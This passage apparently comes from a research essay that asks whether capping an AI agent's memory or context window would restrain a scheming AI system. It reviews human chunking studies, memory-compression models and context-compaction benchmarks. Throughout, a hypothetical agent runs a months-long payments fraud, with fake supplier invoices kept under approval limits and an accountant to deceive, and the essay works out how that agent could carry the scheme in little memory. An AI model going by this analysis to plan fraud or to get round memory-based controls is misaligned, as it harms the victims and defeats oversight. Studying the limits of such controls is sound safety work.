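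The habit was weaker in short problems. When the large loss was only 70 points, volunteers with three moves to plan would accept it to reach the gain behind it. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss. Here a limited planner misses plans whose results get worse before they get better. The habit may not restrain a scheming AI system, because in people it looks like a reflex rather than a necessary result of having little memory. The depth-first planners that Korf analysed also store very little, and they do not stop at a loss.

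People also tend to leave unlikely outcomes out of their planning. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found this in a three-step game where a risky move had one likely result and two less likely ones. Older adults planned less deeply than younger ones. But a shallow plan does not always mean that someone has reached their limit. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's opening moves in a puzzle with those of simulated planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. The best match was usually the planner that looked just far enough to solve the puzzle, even when that took eight steps.

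Another way to reduce the work is to break a plan into parts. If someone planning eight two-way choices first settles on a good halfway point, each half has 2⁴ = 16 sequences, so there are 32 to consider instead of 256. In *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (2015), Huys and several collaborators found that people chose subgoals that saved nearly as much computation as possible. People also reused favourite sequences of moves as single actions, much as Morse operators come to hear whole words.

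Subgoals help most when memory is poor. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* reports a simulation of planners that tended to lose their place when they imagined long sequences of actions. Planners that jumped from subgoal to subgoal could reach the goal when those that imagined every step failed completely. But the choice of subgoals matters, because a bad one can rule out the best plan. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes a model in which people look for subgoals that serve many tasks in the same surroundings, and balance the quality of their plans against the effort of planning.

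### What chess players store

The best-known evidence on chunks and skill comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which built on work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on another board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. For others, they put the same pieces on random squares.

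On the first attempt at the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did not simply have a better memory. Recognising the game also helped him only slightly. In a further test with nine positions from master games, he recognised four within a second and recalled 83 percent of the pieces in those, against 79 percent in the others.

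Chase and Simon wanted to know which pieces belonged together in the players' memories, so they filmed the reconstructions and measured the time between placements. Players put down several pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more. Pieces within a burst usually stood next to each other, had the same colour or defended one another. Pieces separated by a pause had much less in common. Chase and Simon concluded that each burst came from a single chunk.

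They also proposed that the player holds only a label for each chunk in working memory and uses it to locate the chunk's contents in long-term memory. Recognising a chunk and storing its label takes about two seconds, and the player can then retrieve the chunk's pieces at intervals of a few tenths of a second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's pointer does the same job as this label.

The study had only one player at each level, and its method made chunks look smaller than they are. A hand can hold only a few chess pieces, so a player has to pause to pick up more even in the middle of a chunk. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, had players rebuild positions on a computer screen as well as on a physical board. The players usually used no more than three chunks, but on the screen some of the masters' chunks had as many as 15 pieces. A master who recalls 24 pieces in three chunks of eight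 is holding fewer chunks than either Miller's or Cowan's limit.

### From seven digits to seventy-nine

Chess masters take years to build their chunks, so psychologists usually see only the result. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon observed the process from the start in a college student with about average memory, known as S.F., and reported it in *Science* in 1980. For about an hour a day, three to five days a week, S.F. listened to random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, his span had risen from 7 digits to 79.

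S.F. was a keen runner who began turning groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group didn't make a sensible time, he could turn it into an age or a date. To recall the groups in order, he combined several of them into a larger group, and later combined those into even larger ones. When he recalled a list, he worked down from the top level to the digits.

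All of his improvement came from his knowledge of running and the system he had built around it, and his working memory had not grown. He almost never made a group of more than four digits, and his span fell back to about six when the experimenters switched from digits to consonants. When they gave him lists designed so that few groups would make running times, he did almost as badly as he had at the beginning.

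S.F.'s span grew from about 23 bits to 262, more than Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 192-bit short tape could hold. His working memory could not hold that much, but at any moment he needed only the current group and his place in the hierarchy. The rest was already in long-term memory.

### Retrieving instead of holding

Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch turned this explanation into a general theory in their 1995 paper *Long-Term Working Memory*. They argued that people can store new material in long-term memory quickly when they know the subject very well. The older view was that such storage was too slow and unreliable to help with a task in progress. In their theory, an expert stores new material in long-term memory as it arrives, links it to familiar cues, and keeps only those cues in working memory. Each cue can bring back a large structure, which may contain cues for others.

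Researchers described a waiter, J.C., who could remember up to 20 dinner orders without writing anything down. He grouped the customers in fours and sorted their orders by type of food. He remembered salad dressings by their first letters, so blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar again, and Thousand Island became the word BOOT. A cue such as "dressings, first four customers" was then enough for him to recall all four choices.

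Interruptions test the theory well because a new task should wipe out whatever a person is only holding in mind. When experimenters stopped people partway through a text and gave them unrelated work for half a minute, they understood the rest as well as before and lost only a fraction of a second on the first sentence after the break. Chess players who do another task after looking at a position also forget very little of it. In the experiments by Robbins and colleagues, by contrast, the distraction began before the players saw the position and interfered with storing it.

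Blindfold chess is an extreme case, because the player never sees the board and only hears the opponent's moves. In 2016 the grandmaster Timur Gareyev played 48 such games at once and won most of them. Forty-eight positions could not fit into four chunks, however large, so Gareyev had to retrieve each game on its turn and store the change before moving to the next. According to *Chess as a Behavioral Model*, masters can form long-term memories of whole positions within seconds, although their memory for other things is ordinary.

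Psychologists still disagree about how experts store new material so fast. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon proposed that frequently used chunks develop into templates, which have a fixed core and blanks that a player can fill in quickly. A master who recognises a standard opening would need to record only how the current game differs from it. Ericsson and Kintsch gave more weight to systems of cues that people build deliberately, as S.F. did. On either account, experts can use far more newly seen information than working memory holds.

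### Do experts look further ahead?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chess masters are strong because they remember boards well or because they plan well. De Groot asked players to think aloud and found that masters noticed good moves sooner than weaker players, but did not consider more moves or look much further ahead. Building on this result, Chase and Simon proposed that familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, so the master spends time analysing those while the weaker player analyses bad ones.

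Reducing thinking time should hurt search more than recognition, which offers a way to separate the two. Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents simultaneously and had only a fraction of the usual time for each move. He performed about 100 rating points below his tournament standard, which still put him among the best players in the world. Gobet and Simon took this as evidence for recognition. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later found that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so even they benefit from more search.

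Chess is too complicated for anyone to infer a player's search depth from the moves alone. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's choices. The model explores promising moves, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks part of the board. Its planning depth is the number of moves, by both players, in the best sequence it finds.

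In the main experiment, 30 people played for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or about one move in total, even though they played faster by the end. They also gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 90-point advantage is expected to score about 63 percent. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app, depth increased by a similar amount.

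In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

These depths are estimates from a model that predicted about 41 percent of moves exactly, and the figures of four to six moves are probably too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that players report looking less far ahead, and that the model gives lower figures if it stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. The increase in depth with practice is better supported, since it appeared in several versions of the model.

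The same study suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. In a memory test, experienced players were better at rebuilding exactly the patterns that matter for judging a position. If they take in positions faster, they can evaluate more of them in the same time and so search deeper. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcomed the study as a contribution to the debate but described the game as relatively simple. In chess, where players have many more patterns to learn, recognition may account for more of experienced players' advantage. On either view, practice improves planning without increasing the number of chunks a person can hold.

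### Where chunking fails

A chunk helps only with the material it was learned from. The master's advantage nearly vanished on random boards, and S.F. could not use running times to remember letters. Players also recall a real position less well when they see its mirror image, even though every piece keeps its relation to its neighbours. Their chunks evidently include the particular squares as well as the arrangement.

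Chunks also take a long time to learn. The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 of them, and S.F. needed 230 hours to become exceptional at a single task. The people in Smith's experiment understood his scheme after ten minutes but could not yet use it fast enough to benefit fully.

Chunking saves space by treating several items as one, so it doesn't help when a person has to relate those items to one another. Practice only partly removes this limit. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested it by asking people who had experience with such graphs to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on others. Participants managed with three interacting factors, found four much harder, and did no better than chance with five. Someone who has already learned how two of the factors combine can treat them as one, but on a new problem they haven't yet learned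 this.

In the payments fraud, an agent with human-like working memory limits would have trouble if success depended on the interaction of five things it had never seen together. Most of the scheme is more routine than that. An experienced bookkeeper thinks of "register a new supplier" as a single item, even though it involves a dozen forms and checks, and the same is true of sending an invoice or answering an auditor's query. The accountant's reaction is less familiar, but the agent can deal with it when it happens.

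### What two or three pointers can reach

The masters in Gobet and Clarkson's study usually worked with no more than three chunks, about the number of pointers Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow. A machine whose short tape held that many pointers would therefore have roughly the working memory of a very good chess player, provided its long tape held similar knowledge.

If each pointer led to a single word, the system could work with only three words at a time and would struggle to follow an ordinary sentence. If each led to a page, it could work with the goal, the current situation and a possible next step at once. If the records could also contain pointers, the system could store a plan the way S.F. stored his digits, in groups that lead to smaller groups.

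Suppose the top record of a plan points to three stages, each stage points to three tasks, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has 3⁴ = 81 steps, and the whole plan takes 121 records. If every record also includes the address of the one above it, the system can work through the plan with two pointers, one to the current record and one to the record it has just left. Together they show which branch comes next. Going through it all takes 240 lookups, or four minutes at one lookup per second. Six more levels would give the plan 59,049 steps, and the system would still need only two pointers.

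The slow storage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose would seriously handicap a system in a conversation or a fast-moving attack, where a lot happens before the system can save any of it. It would matter much less in the payments fraud, where an agent that took a minute to save a record would still have a week before the next invoice.

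## Learned compression in AI models

Practice lets people do more with the same few chunks, and training can help AI models in a similar way. It can store the results of past searches in the weights, so that a model recognises a good move without working it out. A model can also learn to keep useful notes in a fixed space. Developers can also use training to pack a long passage into a few vectors (lists of numbers) that take up no more of the context window than a few tokens would.

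### Search stored in the weights

Chess programs normally choose a move by searching through many future positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to evaluate every legal move in each position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds per move estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates.

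Their largest model has 270 million weights and a context window of 79 tokens, just enough for one position and one possible move. In a single forward pass, it estimates the chance of winning if that move is played. The software repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also got every move right in 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so the model was not just repeating memorised answers.

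A planner can therefore play very well with almost no working memory if training has already done much of the searching. What it learned still takes up space in the model's weights, which total 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each, about 430 times the 10⁷ bits that Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered workable for long-term storage. Capping the context window would not remove this knowledge.

Chess programs lose some strength without search. In a tournament between programs, the model was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 9 percent of the points. The two differ in more than search, so comparing the same program with and without search is more informative. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, was rated 2418 when it used its network to judge only the positions one move ahead. With a search of 400 simulated continuations, its rating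 rose to 2858. The same change raised the rating of AlphaZero, an earlier program of this kind, from 1992 to 2470.

That search doesn't need much memory. Each simulation adds about one position to the tree, so 400 simulations would take roughly 31,000 tokens in the format that Ruoss and colleagues used. The knowledge in the weights mainly saves computing time, as Korf's pattern databases did.

The model's other weakness comes from having no memory of the game. When several moves win, the model may give each of them a near 100 percent chance of winning. It can then start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them looked certain to win. A note of a few tokens saying which plan the model was following might have worked just as well.

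Better network designs have since narrowed the gap. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, which the Leela Chess Zero team described in 2024, outperforms their own models of similar size and uses less computation.

### Rewriting a fixed memory

Recognition is not enough when a task depends on new facts, such as the contents of a long document. In *MEMAGENT*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to take notes on such documents in a fixed amount of space. Their system has a context window of about 8,000 tokens and divides the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. The model receives the question, the first chunk and its current memory, which is ordinary text of up to 1,024 tokens. It writes a new memory to replace the old one, and the harness then replaces the chunk with the next. After the last chunk, the model answers the question using only its memory. A document of 3.5 million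 tokens takes 700 rounds.

One question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk did not mention the film, but the model noted a New York music production team as possibly relevant. The third chunk included the director's name, Adriana Trigiani, and the fact that she lived in Greenwich Village. The model wrote both facts down and kept them until the end.

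The model learned what to keep through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever led to a reward. It made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned one point if the final answer was correct and zero otherwise, with no separate score for the notes. When an attempt scored above the average of the 16, training made all of its memory updates more likely, including those from long before the answer.

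The training documents had at most 60,000 tokens. For the main test, Yu and colleagues took 128 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article and hid the relevant articles among irrelevant ones. They compared MemAgent with models that read the document in the usual way, including QwenLong-L1, a model trained for long documents, and a version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the systems answered correctly.

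| Document length in tokens | MemAgent (14 billion weights) | QwenLong-L1 (32 billion) | Qwen2.5-1M (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | not tested | not tested |

MemAgent's score fell by only 12 questions out of 128 between the shortest documents and the longest. QwenLong-L1 could take in only 120,000 tokens in this test, so its result at 896,000 tokens is not a fair comparison. But its score had already dropped by more than half at 112,000 tokens, within that limit. The million-token model could take in the whole 896,000-token document but answered no questions correctly, so a large window evidently does not guarantee that a model can use what is in it.

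Yu and colleagues also varied the size of the memory from 256 to 4,096 tokens and found performance robust across the range. In one version of the test, they shrank the chunks as the memory grew to keep their combined size constant. On a set of shorter but denser documents, the 14-billion-weight model averaged 51.0 percent with 1,024 tokens of memory and 48.5 percent with 4,096. More memory did not help, probably because the questions needed few facts.

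Reinforcement learning made much more difference than memory size. Without it, the same procedure still beat reading the document in the usual way, but scores fell substantially as documents got longer. On the denser documents, the procedure helped little without this training and sometimes made results worse. The procedure is easy to copy. *SKYRL-AGENT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it for a different model by adding a single tool that summarizes the current chunk and passes the summary on to the next.

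### Why so little memory was enough

A document of 3.5 million tokens is about 3,400 times the size of MemAgent's 1,024-token memory. No method could preserve a whole document in so little space. MemAgent doesn't have to, because the model knows the question before it starts reading and the answer depends on a few sentences. A simpler method confirms how little of the text matters. When a search tool gave an ordinary 14-billion-weight model only the eight most relevant articles, the model still answered 64.8 percent of the questions about the longest documents.

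A reader who knows the question in advance can remember much less of a document. Suppose a document lists the ten-digit account numbers of 10,000 suppliers. A reader who knows which supplier matters needs to keep only one number, or about 33 bits, while a reader who will find out later has to keep them all. That takes about 332,000 bits, roughly 19 times what 1,024 tokens can hold at 17 bits per token.

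*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) derives a limit on every kind of compressed memory. Suppose the answer contains H bits of information that are not in the question, and the memory holds B bits. If there are N possible answers, the chance of a wrong answer is at least (H − B − 1)/log₂ N. For the random 40-digit code described earlier, H and log₂ N are both about 133 bits. A system with half that much memory would get the code wrong at least 49 percent of the time, and in practice almost always. Training can help a system use its B bits well but cannot lower the bound.

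This explains why some tasks compress much better than others. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, however long the document is, while an exact quotation may need hundreds. Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate that not knowing the question in advance adds only as many bits as it takes to specify the question, which would be 13 in the supplier example. That estimate is far too low when the possible answers are unrelated, as with account numbers.

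MemAgent can fail by discarding a fact before its relevance is clear. One question was about the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode called "The Hard Easy". In round 143, the model processed a passage identifying Brian Doyle-Murray as Bill Murray's older brother. The guest stars had not yet come up, so the model treated the fact as irrelevant and left it out of its memory. A passage in round 215 named Doyle-Murray as a guest star, but the model could not go back to the earlier passage.

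In another case, the model recognised the important fact but still lost it. It was looking for the headquarters of a company where a singer had worked, and had filled its memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies. When it found the right one, it added the entry at the end, where the token limit cut it off. The model later learned which company the singer had worked for, but answered with the wrong city from one of the irrelevant entries.

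Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors will grow at an accelerating rate when an agent repeatedly summarizes its history and cannot recover what it has dropped. They note that hardly anyone measures the effects of repeated summarization. MemAgent replaced its memory up to 700 times, and its scores show no clear sign of this acceleration. But it had to retain only two or three facts, and an agent tracking hundreds of commitments might do much worse.

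### A memory for multi-step tasks

MemAgent reads what the harness gives it and makes no choices until the end. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that also has to decide what to do next. At each turn, the agent writes an "internal state" that combines its notes with its reasoning, then issues a search query. When the results arrive, it writes a new internal state that incorporates them, and the harness deletes the older material. The context never contains more than two internal states, two queries and one set of results.

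Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1, a model with 7 billion weights, on tasks that combined two unrelated questions, and rewarded it for each correct answer. They then tested it on up to 16 questions at once and compared it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model twice its size that kept its full history. With two questions, MEM1 answered an average of 0.71 correctly and the larger model 0.73. With 16 questions, MEM1 averaged 1.97 correct answers and the larger model 0.57. MEM1's context peaked at about 1,040 tokens on the 16-question task, compared with 3,840 for the larger model.

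The paper presents this as a 3.5-fold improvement, but MEM1 still got about seven out of eight questions wrong. Its small memory may not have been the main reason. The agent had at most 20 turns for the 16 questions. That allowed barely more than one search per question, and many questions require two.

Training was again essential. An untrained model of the same size, with the same instructions and the same deletion of old material, correctly answered an average of only 0.40 of the 16 questions. Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation. On single questions, the version of MEM1 trained on rewards answered 41 percent correctly, compared with 30 percent for a version trained to copy examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

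The trained agent also managed its work in ways that resemble planning. It kept separate notes on each question, and when it made no progress on one, it moved on to another that looked easier. Zhou and colleagues observed these behaviors in the agent's internal states but did not measure how often they occurred.

MEM1's one test outside question answering used WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The agent has to search, open product pages, choose options such as size and colour, and go back when a product turns out to be wrong. A version of MEM1 trained in this store earned an average reward of 70.9 out of 100 with a peak context of 810 tokens. AgentLM-13B, the best of the other agents, earned 70.8 with a peak of 2,360 tokens.

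GPT-4o, which had no special training for the store, scored 25.5 with its full history and 13.8 when the harness deleted old material as it did for MEM1. MEM1 had learned to work under that restriction and got the best result in the test. An experimenter who shrinks an agent's context and measures the effect immediately may therefore overestimate how much a cap would restrain the agent in the long run.

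### Packing text into vectors

MemAgent and MEM1 store their memories as ordinary words, but a model can read more compact input. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. In the version with 8 billion weights, each token enters the network as a vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, such a vector has room for 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,860 tokens. Nearly all possible vectors correspond to no token, but a developer can feed them to the model directly.

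Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a passage and left the model's weights unchanged. They adjusted the vector's numbers in up to 5,000 small steps to make the model predict each next token of the passage correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce passages of 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy. With a smaller Llama model, sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens.

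The method worked equally well on stories that appeared online after the model's release, so the model had not simply memorized the passages in training. For random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity depends on how hard a passage is for the model to predict, regardless of its length, because the vector has to supply only the information that the model could not predict on its own.

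The method is too slow for an agent to use as it works, because every passage needs its own vector and finding one took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer passages. It saves positions in the context window but not storage, since the vector takes up about 25 percent more bits than the plain text. A cap on positions would therefore miss most of what a vector can hold, while a cap on bits would not. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 192-bit tape has room for only 12 of the vector's 4,096 numbers.

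Later work shows that a model can reproduce a text without being able to use it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progressive Cramming* that the 99 percent figure comes from a lenient test, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. When a model writes the passage by itself, a mistake in the first or second token can make everything after it wrong. They therefore lengthened each passage one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce all of it perfectly. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B still held 1,438 tokens on average.

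They then tested whether models could work normally with such a vector in the context. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, even when the context also included the original text. When the models had to write out their answers, performance collapsed almost completely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into producing a particular sequence and does not give it information it can use flexibly. An agent could perhaps store a document this way and write it out later, but it could not reason about the contents while they remained in the vector.

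Practical systems use a second network, or an adapted copy of the model, trained to turn any text into vectors in one pass. Their compression ratios are much lower when they have to preserve the exact text, typically no more than 10 to 1 according to Kuratov and colleagues. Systems that aim to keep only the useful content can compress more. *FlexComp* (2026) describes compressors that represent 510 tokens with a single vector, and *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) replaces the output of each of an agent's tools with learned vectors.

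Quality falls as the compression ratio rises, and *LatentPress* (2026) lists six kinds of failure that appear. Some are obvious, such as blank answers or endless repetition. The most troublesome is a fluent answer in the right format that contains the wrong fact, because neither the agent nor its user would have reason to doubt it. One cause may be overlap among the vectors. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) found that a standard compressor's vectors often drew on the same parts of a text and left other parts poorly covered. *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a detector that flags a vector when the text contained more information than the vector could hold. An agent with such a detector could go back to the original text if it still had access.

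### From answering questions to planning

Apart from chess and WebShop, nearly all of these tests measure question answering, where the document stays the same whatever the model does and a wrong note does no harm until the final answer. In a long plan, the agent acts on its notes along the way, and its mistakes change the situation it faces next.

The most important condition for MemAgent's success, that the reader knows the question, partly carries over to an agent with a goal, which can judge each new fact by whether it helps the plan. In the payments fraud, the agent spends most of its day on honest bookkeeping that it can forget. The strategy, the date and size of the last invoice, the approval limit and the main details of the fake firm would fit easily into 1,024 tokens. The full 1,300-token record of invoices would not fit, but "weekly since January, always under 400 dollars" would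 do for most purposes.

But the agent could not foresee everything the accountant might ask. If it mentioned the cleaning firm's manager by name on the phone in January and saw no reason to write the name down, it would be in the same position in June as MemAgent was with Bill Murray's brother. Learned compression is therefore best suited to plans whose important facts are recognisable at the time, and is less reliable when other people decide afterwards which details matter.

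Such an agent would also be hard to train, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable way to score them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MEM1 relies on tasks with clear, checkable rewards. Nobody could run a six-month fraud thousands of times to teach an agent which notes to keep. But the agent might learn the skill from harmless work. MemAgent trained only on questions about documents, yet this training also made the 14-billion-weight model somewhat better at summarizing government reports and meetings. MEM1 trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then performed about as well with live web searches. A developer who trained an agent to manage long, legitimate projects in a small context could give it much of the note-taking ability that a harmful project would need.

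## Notes, files and tools as external memory

A planner that compresses its memory can discard a fact it later needs. If it writes the fact down somewhere permanent, it only has to remember where to look. People use notes and calendars this way, and most AI agents can do the same because their harness lets them save files and run programs.

### How people use notes

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical actions that reduce the mental work a task requires. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people learned pairs of words and could save some of them on a computer. They chose the hardest pairs, and did better on the test when they could look at what they had saved. *Metacognitive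 training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that external reminders can reduce memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. *Offloading items from memory* reports that people with less short-term memory write more down when they have the choice.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. One objection is that Otto has to find the entry and read it, as he would read a street sign. They replied that this difference is superficial if he always has the notebook with him and trusts it without question. Whether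 they are right hardly matters for a memory cap, because Otto can use the notebook to reach the museum either way.

Real patients with amnesia have more trouble using a notebook than Otto does. It can help them keep appointments and follow a routine, but it doesn't bring back the experience of past events, and it is useless if they forget to open it. Therapists therefore teach patients what each section is for, then practise using the notebook with them in daily life. An electronic calendar can remove the need to remember to check by sending an alert at the right time. *Google Calendar*, a case study, describes a candidate for such help, a man with a severe head injury who had missed important medical appointments and relied on his family to remember things for him.

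Notes also have to be accurate, and their owner has to believe them. The British musician Clive Wearing, who lost almost all ability to form new memories, repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out his earlier entries as false. Healthy people tend to make the opposite mistake of trusting false notes. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports experiments in which people rarely noticed when someone had added an item to the information they had saved, and often came to remember the added item as genuine.

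### Shrinking the window but keeping the files

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much AI agents lose when they must work in a small context window. Its harness gives the model a shell, a text interface for running programs and handling files. The model types one command, sees the result, and then types the next.

The study compared three ways of managing the context. With full history, every command and result stays in the window until the task ends. With compaction at a threshold, the model writes a summary when the context reaches a set size, such as 12,000 tokens, and the harness starts a fresh context with only the original task and the summary. A higher hard limit, such as 16,000 tokens, leaves room for writing the summary. The third method allows one action per context. The model reads the task and its latest summary, runs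 one command, looks at the result and updates the summary. The harness then discards everything except the task and the updated summary.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long-horizon tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from well-known software projects, which the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 similar problems in nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. In τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules, and in BFCLv3 it carries out a series of requests with simulated tools.

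The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed with full history and with the tightest limit that Belcak and colleagues tried on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tightest limit in tokens | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, limited | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16,000 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 16,000 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
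| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16,000 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES | 16,000 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 | 12,000 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| τ²-bench | 8,000 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

These limits lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 0.6 percentage points on average and GPT 5.6 Sol's by about 1.1. Across all 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, the change from full history ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

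The gains are probably due in part to chance. The 5.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to five tasks out of 89. GPT 5.6 Sol gained its 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 48,000 tokens. Half of its full-history runs there finished within 18,000 tokens, so most never needed a compaction.

The tighter limits are a better test. With a 16,000-token limit, GPT 5.6 Sol compacted its context a median of twice per task on SWE-bench Verified, and 61 times on one task. Losses were most consistent on FRAMES, where both models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower at every limit. An incomplete summary does more harm to an agent combining facts from many articles than to one repairing a program it can reopen.

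Allowing only one action per context hurt performance surprisingly little. GPT 5.6 Sol completed 82.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, down from 84.4 percent with full history, and 84.3 percent of Terminal-Bench, down from 87.6 percent. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as with full history, and improved on Terminal-Bench from 47.2 to 51.8 percent. The largest context in a typical task was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, while some tasks with full history used 130,000 to 200,000.

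Belcak and colleagues also ran five weaker, open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, and all of them did worse at 16,000 tokens. Four lost 3.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mainly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Other experiments have also found serious losses from compaction, so the results for Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol do not hold for every agent.

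An agent with a smaller context window can also write more. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol's total output rose from 3.1 million tokens with full history to 5.3 million at the tightest limit. But each token costs less to produce when the context is short. For three large open-weight models, Belcak and colleagues measured costs per token that were 3.6 to 7 times lower at 16,000 tokens of context than at 256,000. Developers therefore have a commercial reason, separate from any safety concern, to train agents that work well in small windows.

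### What a summary can and cannot keep

Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries for continuing an agent's work focused on what remained to be done, and that an even-handed summary of what the agent had done was a poor basis for further work. The best summaries contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, the conditions for calling the task finished, and any facts or file locations that the remaining work would need. The same structure worked for programming, research and customer service.

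Some information loss is unavoidable. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a tool to toss coins and may later have to report the result of any toss. Like the turns of the safe's dial described earlier, the tosses follow no rule, so a summary of 1,000 tokens can record at most 17,000 of them. Once the agent has made more tosses than that, it will get some answers wrong, however well it writes the summary.

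Their remedy is for the harness to save every message in a log and give the agent a tool for reading parts of it. The agent can then look up toss number 9,412 without keeping the others in its context. The problem becomes finding a passage in a long document, which Belcak and colleagues tested separately.

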